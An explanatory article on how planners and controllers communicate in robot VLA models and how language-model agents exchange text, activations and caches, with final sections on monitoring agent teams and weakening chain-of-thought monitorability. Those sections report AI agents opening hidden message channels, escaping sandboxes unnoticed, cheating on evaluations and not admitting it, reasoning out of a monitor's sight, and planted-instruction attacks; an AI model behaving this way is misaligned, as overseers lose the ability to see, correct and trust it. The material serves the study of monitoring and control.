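Most of the robots below use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a vision-language model trained further to produce robot movements. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) queries one such model twice for each movement. The first query contains the camera image and the task, such as "close the pistachio jar", and the model returns a phrase like "rotate arm right". The second query adds this phrase to the image and the task, and the model returns the movement. The same network is therefore both the planner and the controller. The task can influence the movement directly as well as through the phrase, because the second query contains both.

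The controller interprets the planner's phrase according to what the camera shows. "Move arm forward" made the arm tilt towards a napkin dispenser in one scene and avoid a cereal dispenser in another. The wording also matters. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, the robot did much worse, perhaps because the numbers didn't preserve the similarities between phrases.

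To intervene, a person presses a key and types another phrase, which goes directly into the second query. The robot can display its current phrase first, so the person knows what it is about to do. On eight difficult tasks, RT-H succeeded in 40% of trials on its own and in nearly all trials with these corrections.

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) let people correct a two-armed robot by voice. The planner chooses a new instruction every four seconds. A person can say "stop" and then, for example, "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which temporarily replaces the planner's instruction.

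In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) send the person's words to the planner instead. "That's not trash" doesn't describe a movement, so a controller trained on simple commands couldn't use it. But the planner also receives the camera images and can infer that the robot should put the bowl back down. The planner chooses a new instruction every second, or as soon as the person speaks.

Shi, Ichter and colleagues tested the robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking groceries. The robot's planner gave correct instructions over 40% more often than GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, did with the same controller. GPT-4o sometimes lost track of the scene and issued commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". A VLA model with no separate planner, trained on the same data, often cleared every object when asked to clear only some.

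### Retraining the planner on corrections

A correction also produces a training example, because it pairs the camera images with the instruction the planner should have given. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected runs per task and retrained only the first query on the corrections. For comparison, they steered the robot's arm directly to correct RT-2, an earlier model with no intermediate phrases, and retrained it on those movements.

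| Model | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected in words | 40% | 63% |
| RT-2, corrected by moving the arm | 25% | 13% |

The researchers suspect that the human-steered movements differed too much from those RT-2 had learned. RT-H's corrected runs contained only movements its own controller had produced, but these were not always good. Training the second query on them as well raised RT-H's success rate by only 9 percentage points.

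Shi, Hu and colleagues likewise froze the controller and retrained only the planner. They included the two seconds before each correction, to allow for the person's reaction time. The table shows success at successive stages of each task, and the range of gains across those stages in percentage points:

| Task | Success without corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
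| Pack one, two or three items | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Add one, two or three ingredients to a bag | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Pick up plate and sponge, then clean the plate | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The original training data contained instructions for recovering from mistakes, but the planner rarely used them. After retraining, it issued instructions such as "open the gripper wider" on its own. The gains were measured over 20 trials per condition.

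*Hi Robot* trains its planner on invented requests instead of recorded corrections. Another model receives the camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the lettuce", and writes a request a person might have made beforehand, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner then learns to produce the instruction from the request. When trained without this data, the planner ignored remarks like "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches for people who had said not to include them.

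### Correct instructions that the controller cannot follow

Replacing an instruction can help only if the controller can carry out the new one. Belkhale and colleagues describe a case in which a person correctly typed "move arm left" but the arm overshot the bowl. Such failures were rare on familiar tasks but more likely on unfamiliar ones, where corrections are most needed. More detailed phrases would guide the controller better, but they would be harder for the planner to predict.

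A person who gives every instruction can serve as a nearly ideal planner, so the remaining failures come mainly from the controller. In *Hi Robot*, the controller was almost flawless when a person gave the instructions, so the planner was the weaker part. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the controller limited performance. Even with live corrections from a person, the robot packed all three items in at most half of the trials, and the retrained planner did nearly as well as the person. Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the controller.

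Part of the problem is that the planner may not know what the controller can do. The two modules in *Hi Robot* learn about each other's abilities only through their training examples. Later designs address this in several ways:

- *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) prompts its planner to give one command that the robot can finish within 10 seconds, and to consider from earlier steps what the controller can do.
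- *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains the controller to accept several kinds of command.
- *τ0-VLA* (2026) lets the planner spend extra computation on an instruction before issuing it.

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) reports that the rules for ending each step and the controller's responsiveness to commands matter as much as the planner's size.

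### Vectors instead of words

Some planners send the controller a vector. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) argues that this frees the planner from the limits of language. A vector could, for instance, specify a curved path that no short phrase describes. In *Helix*, Figure's 2025 humanoid robot system, a 7-billion-parameter model condenses the camera images, the robot's state and the command into a single vector. According to *Towards Agentic Robots*, the model produces a new vector 7 to 9 times a second, while the controller uses the latest vector to act 200 times a second.

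*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes a robot called HiRT in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast controller in this way. The design doubled the control frequency and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%. But the speed comes partly from running the two modules at different rates, which robots that use words can do too. For example, *Hi Robot*'s planner runs about once a second while its controller runs much faster.

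A vector also makes it easier to train the planner and controller together, since training can adjust it in small steps, but people can't read it. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) identifies the lack of a readable intermediate output as the main difference between these systems and those with separate plans. A person watching Helix can't spot a wrong instruction before the arm moves, or type a better one.

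Designers can still give the vector a defined meaning. *DIAL* (2026) trains its planner to predict the visual features of a future subgoal, penalising any difference from the real features. An experimenter could therefore compare the vector with the features of real images. Pictures may also suit controllers better than words, since *Towards Agentic Robots* cites a controlled comparison in which controllers followed visual plans more faithfully than written ones.

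### Steering a robot through its activations

When there are no readable instructions, an experimenter can try to change activations inside the VLA model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons whose output promotes words with a common theme, such as "fast" or "slow", and fixed the activity of 10 or 20 of them at a chosen value. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons made a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA move 27.7% further on average than fixing the "slow" ones.

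On a real arm with another model, steering the "low" neurons produced lower movements, and steering the "slow" neurons produced slower ones. Steering the "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference. Adding the corresponding word to the prompt had less effect than steering. However, in the speed test the arm always carried out the unsteered movement while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test doesn't show whether a slowed robot would still finish its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a constant push raised the arm but didn't achieve a high success rate, and proposes adjusting the push continuously as the robot moves.

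Transplants can show what kind of information the activations carry. Some VLA models have a language side, which reads the images and the instruction, and an action expert, which produces the movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them at every step of another. In the model π0.5, the movements matched the recorded task better than the requested one in 99.6% of cases, excluding near-ties. The rate was 52.1% in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5.

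After the transplant, the robot reached for the place where the recorded task's object had been. On a real arm, the object was moved 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. If the transplant had carried a request, the robot would have looked for the object in the new scene, just as a language model answered "Paris" after receiving a request for a city.

Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why they often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The transplant is weak evidence for this conclusion because it replaced the activations at every action position near the end of the expert's 18 layers, where it may have copied a finished movement, like a late transplant in a language model. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the random noise from which the model generates its movements.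 Without a transplant, the arm did go to the displaced object.

The language side behaves more like a channel for requests. On a set of tasks where the scene doesn't reveal the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of trials with an empty instruction. Transplanting the language side's activations from a run with the right instruction raised this to 80%, close to the usual 90%. In four of the five models, editing only the instruction's positions restored the goal, while random edits of the same size and edits from the wrong task did not.

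When the scene makes the goal obvious, a model may ignore its instruction. One model succeeded in 96% of trials on such tasks with an empty instruction. Probes could still identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so this is another case where information is present but has little effect. Ignoring instructions also limits what a person can achieve by rewording a command. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

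### Noise that divides the work

A readable message helps little if the planner has to specify every detail. In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in simulated robots made of repeated parts, such as legs. Each part has a smaller module that moves its joints, and a main controller, called the boss, sends each module a vector.

Suppose a robot arm with five joints pushes a lever. Ideally, the planner would send only the lever's angle, and the controller would coordinate the joints. But the planner could instead send five joint commands for the controller to pass on unchanged. The robot would work equally well, but a new planner would have to relearn how to coordinate the joints. Limiting the signal to one number would prevent this, though it makes training very difficult.

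Tjandrasuwita and colleagues instead keep a wide signal and add random noise $\eta$ to it while the network learns to imitate an expert controller $F$. For a boss $B$, a module $W$ and a robot state $s$, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(W(B(s)+\eta) - F(s)\big)^2\right].$$

The error with noise is approximately the error without noise plus a penalty for how much the noise changes the module's output. If the signal consists of five joint commands, noise disrupts the coordination between the joints. A module that has learned this coordination can ignore most of the noise, and the rest only changes the lever's angle slightly.

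The researchers checked whether training with noise narrowed the channel by measuring how strongly a module's output responds to changes in each direction of the signal. Most directions had effects of similar size without noise, but with noise a few directions had most of the effect. The channel therefore became narrow in practice, although the vector was as long as before.

They then moved the trained modules to new robots and trained a new boss. With modules from a six-legged centipede, a twelve-legged one needed about half as much training as with the best alternative method. In a separate test on the original robot, modules were less useful to a new boss if they had been trained without noise, or with a direct penalty on their sensitivity to the signal.

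The designers had already assigned the joints to modules, and the noise affected only how much of the coordination each module learned. The experiments measured how quickly a new boss learns but did not test how well a person could control the robot through the signal. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues suggest that each strong direction corresponds to a skill. An experimenter could test this by changing the signal along one direction at a time and watching how the robot moves.

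## Messages between language-model agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. In a team of agents, one may plan, another write code and a third check it. Each module is a whole model, so the boundaries between modules are already clear. Agents in most teams exchange text. Researchers have also tried letting models exchange activations directly, which is usually faster, but people can't read the activations as they can text.

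### Text, activations and caches

A model sends text by writing a message one token at a time, and the receiver reads it as part of its prompt. A person can read the message or replace it with a different one. But the sender has to compress what it has computed into words, and writing them takes time.

An activation message is a transplant between two models, with the sender as donor and the receiver as recipient.

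The third option is to send the key-value cache. While a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If the receiver gets this cache, its attention heads can read the sender's tokens as though it had processed them itself. The cache is a very wide channel. A model with 36 layers, each storing 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values, would send 73,728 numbers per token. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists whole caches as the messages that take the most resources to transfer.

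### Sending a single activation

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, took the sender's activation $a$ and the receiver's activation $b$, each at the last token of that agent's prompt. They tried replacing $b$ with $a$, with the sum of the two and with their average. Both activations came from layer 26, late in the network. The method needs no training.

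The method was tested on two games, each played by two copies of the same Llama model. In Countries, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver must name the country Alice is in. In Tip Sheets, the sender reads news about three companies and the receiver must choose one to invest in.

| Message | Countries, 3B model | Tip Sheets, 3B model | Countries, 8B model | Tip Sheets, 8B model |
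|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.6% | 2% | 54.3% |
| Text | 69% | 74.3% | 77% | 85.7% |
| Activation (replacing $b$) | 78% | 90.0% | 83% | 95.7% |
| No message needed: one model reads both prompts | 84% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

Replacement worked best. In Countries, adding the two activations gave only 34% with the smaller model, perhaps because the sum is about twice as long as a normal activation.

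The results don't show whether the receiver relays information or recombines it, because the sender could already have worked out from the Acropolis that Alice is in Greece.

Ramesh and Li then paired different models, a 3B Llama as sender and an 8B Llama as receiver, and gave both the same question. They compared activation messages with a debate in which each model answers, reads the other's answer and revises its own. Activations did better on five of seven datasets and equally well on one. The largest gain they report, 27%, is relative (from 37% to 47% on formal logic). On grade-school maths, debate scored 75% and activations 64%, possibly because writing out the steps helps with arithmetic. Activation messages used less than a quarter of the computation that debate did.

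Different models may use different coordinates, so Ramesh and Li also trained a matrix $W$ to convert one model's activations into the other's. They ran both models on 3,072 sentences and minimised the average of $\lVert z - Wy \rVert^2$, where $y$ and $z$ are the sender's and receiver's activations for the same sentence. The conversion helped on four datasets and hurt on three. For example, it raised accuracy on professional law from 30% to 45%, but lowered it on high-school psychology from 85% to 70%.

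Some gains from passing activations between models without converting them are hard to explain. Activations from a small Qwen model that solved 20% of the maths problems raised a Llama model's score from 58% to 75%. Sending the Llama model an activation from an unrelated question would show whether the content of the message caused the gain.

### Converting one model's cache for another

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, called a fuser, to convert caches between models. Both models first read the same question. The method then has four steps:

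1. Match the tokens. Models can cut the same text differently, so each of the receiver's tokens is paired with the sender's token that covers most of it.
2. Match the layers, starting with the last layer of each model and working backwards.
3. Compute a correction from both caches and add it to the receiver's cache.
4. Use a trained gate in each layer to switch the correction on or off.

If $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$, $C^S_{m}$ the sender's cache at the matching layer and $F_n$ the fuser, the new cache is

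$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^S_{m}\big).$$

Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, and left both models unchanged. For comparison, the sender wrote an analysis of the question and the receiver read it. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 37.0% alone. The table gives averages over four multiple-choice tests:

| Sender | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with cache | Time with text | Time with cache |
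|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 s | 0.35 s |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 s | 0.47 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 s | 0.40 s |

Fusing the caches saves time mostly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. In one test, writing an 80-token message took 1,312 milliseconds, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

The accuracy comparison is biased towards caches, because the fuser was trained and the text messages were not. Another experiment helps to separate the effects of training and the message. Fine-tuning the receiver on the same data, with no sender, gave 41.5% accuracy. Training a fuser gave 46.4% when the sender was a second copy of the receiver, and 48.0% when it was a different model. So most of the 11-point gain in the first row of the table doesn't require a sender that has information the receiver lacks. Fu and colleagues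 attribute the remaining 1.6 points to the two models' different understanding of the question.

Keeping the receiver's own cache was essential. When the researchers overwrote it with the converted cache, accuracy fell to 20.7%, far below what the receiver scored on its own. Ramesh and Li could safely replace an activation because they did so at only one token, and the receiver could still read the rest of its prompt.

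*Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the two caches in fixed proportions, without a trained fuser. The blend can outperform both models. However, the caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer.

### A team that writes only the final answer

Conversion is unnecessary if all the agents are copies of one model. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a team, called LatentMAS, with a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The first three write no text at all. Normally a model turns its final activation $h$ into a token and reads that token as its next input. These agents instead feed the activation straight back in, after multiplying it by a matrix:

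$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ turns tokens into input vectors, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns final activations into token scores, and $\dagger$ marks an approximate inverse. The matrix is needed because final activations differ from the input vectors the model normally receives. After up to 80 of these steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own cache.

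LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and teams that exchange text. It also produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran at least four times as fast. On an easy science test, however, a team of Qwen3-8B models scored slightly lower when exchanging caches (98.8%) than when exchanging text (99.1%), though using caches cut the output from 2,085 tokens to 490.

Zou and colleagues prove that receiving a cache has the same effect as processing the sender's inputs and activations directly, so the transfer loses no information. They also calculate that reasoning in activations can be 236 to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text, if activations represent concepts as directions. Both results are about what a message can hold, and neither shows whether the receiver uses it.

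Caches are also awkward to edit selectively. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how the cache grows as it passes down a team of this kind, because each agent adds its own entries to those it received. If an experimenter deletes the critic's entries just before the solver reads the cache, the critic's influence remains, because the refiner computed its entries while attending to the critic's. To remove that influence, the experimenter has to delete the critic's entries before the refiner starts.

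### Sending information and acting on it

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, and positive listening means that the messages change what another agent does. They found that agents can show positive signalling without positive listening.

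The agents were small neural networks playing a simple game in which two agents see the reward for each combination of actions, exchange symbols and then act at the same time. After training, the symbols an agent sent partly predicted its own next action. The mutual information between symbols and actions was 0.202 in the smallest games, so the agents seemed to be signalling what they would do next.

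Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose messages were replaced with random symbols before anyone received them. The mutual information was almost the same, 0.198, although the messages could not have helped. It arose because the networks used the same internal layers to choose actions and messages. With separate networks for the two, it fell to 0.028. Changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. An agent could predict the other's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and message together.

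The same distinction applies to language models. Imagine that a search agent tells a booking agent, "The cheapest flight is on Tuesday." An experimenter can delete the message, replace it with one that names Thursday, or paraphrase it. These made-up results show how often two different booking agents would choose Tuesday in 100 runs:

| Message | Agent that uses the message | Agent that checks prices itself |
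|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 95 |
| Deleted | 30 | 94 |
| Replaced ("Thursday") | 3 | 93 |
| Paraphrased | 94 | 95 |

With the original message, the two agents look identical. Replacement is the most informative test, because the experimenter can predict a specific new answer. Paraphrasing tests whether the agent responds to the meaning. If a paraphrase changed the booking as often as "Thursday" did, the exact wording would matter more than the day. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so the experimenter should send the original message many times to measure that variation.

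Lowe and colleagues warn that deletion, like ablation with zeros, can make a network fail just because the input is unfamiliar. Ramesh and Li's games largely avoid this problem because the receiver gets an ordinary question without the sender's information. The 0% score in Countries therefore shows that the receiver needs the sender's information, but it doesn't show which part of the activation carries that information.

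The other inputs have to stay fixed while the message changes. Suppose an agent always chooses the best reply to the action its partner announces. The payoffs differ from game to game, so after each announcement it will choose each of two actions about half the time. Data pooled across games would therefore suggest that the agent ignores the messages. Lowe and colleagues avoid this by trying every possible message within the same game and measuring how the action probabilities change. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, also treats causal influence as the test of real communication.

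### Results that no other part reads

In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an open-source agent system and found the same gap between sending a message and using it. The system has 25 modules named after ideas from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace". The modules are ordinary code around a single language model, not separate models, but each is supposed to influence what the system does.

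AI agents with read-only access traced each module's computed value through the code. A value counted as reaching the output only if it could change what the system decided or returned. In 18 modules, it never reached the output. Four others contributed only decorative text or unused metadata, and two did real work that the system discarded or replaced with a fake success. The last module sent a real request to the language model but left out all seven results it had computed for that request.

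Chen and colleagues also tested 11 modules by changing their inputs or internal values, after writing down what they expected. The "global workspace" gave the same score for 200 different sets of contents. Another module's broadcast function ran but contained no instructions. A log of which functions had run would not have revealed either problem.

Two repairs show that a broken link can be the main fault. A planning module solved 1 of 36 tasks as shipped and all 36 after the researchers fixed five defects. Connecting a controller's unused output cut its error by 52%, though only in a single run on a task chosen to suit it. Other modules produced no output worth connecting. The "causal reasoning" module, for example, guessed the direction of cause and effect no better than chance, and repairing it would have meant writing a new one.

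The audit covers one system in full and only one module of another, so it can't show how common such modules are. The researchers also didn't check whether a second set of auditors would reach the same verdicts. But none of the 11 experiments contradicted the traced code, and the method takes little enough effort to use before anyone tries to steer a system through one of its named modules.

### Monitoring a team

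The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. When agents exchange text, the simplest evidence is a log of their messages, which a person or another language model can read. With LatentMAS, the log would contain only the solver's answer.

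A detector can also track who messages whom, how often and when, without reading the content. If a coding agent normally writes only to a testing agent, a burst of messages to the agent that handles payments should be investigated. This works even when the agents exchange caches that nobody can read. It would miss a harmful message between two agents that always talk to each other, and it only covers channels that the monitor records.

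Agents can find other channels when one is removed. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had left each other messages in an internal database. After researchers removed that channel, the agents reportedly found another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, including proactive searches for it.

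A monitor needs a decoder to read messages made of activations. One option is a model that translates activations into text, like those researchers have tried on Claude. Ramesh and Li instead suggest describing a message by the beliefs it produces in the receiving model. A monitor could pass the activation to a copy of the receiver and ask it a question, such as where Alice is. The answer would show what the receiver can learn from the message, which may differ from how it uses the message during the task.

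Attackers can also tamper with messages. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions succeeded between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time, depending on the model.

### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. They use the intermediate results in this text in later steps, and monitors can read it too. The text is useful to monitors only if the model needs to write down the steps that matter and does so.

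In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on AISI's pre-release tests of new models. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would not detect any of this work.

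Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In an earlier OpenAI study of 13 models, described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. These tests measure whether models can control their reasoning when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often models hide their reasoning without being asked.

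AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. In these tests, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total. The other 55% of attempts include both failed and detected escapes, so these numbers don't show how often the monitor detected an escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

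A model's written reasoning can leave out the steps a monitor needs to see. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (July 2026) reported on AISI tests in which all five models cheated at least once in 475 runs each. Some wrote almost no reasoning about the step that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

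OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the trend to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that predict text better also solve more problems without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become a weaker basis for monitoring as models become more capable. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when the behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.
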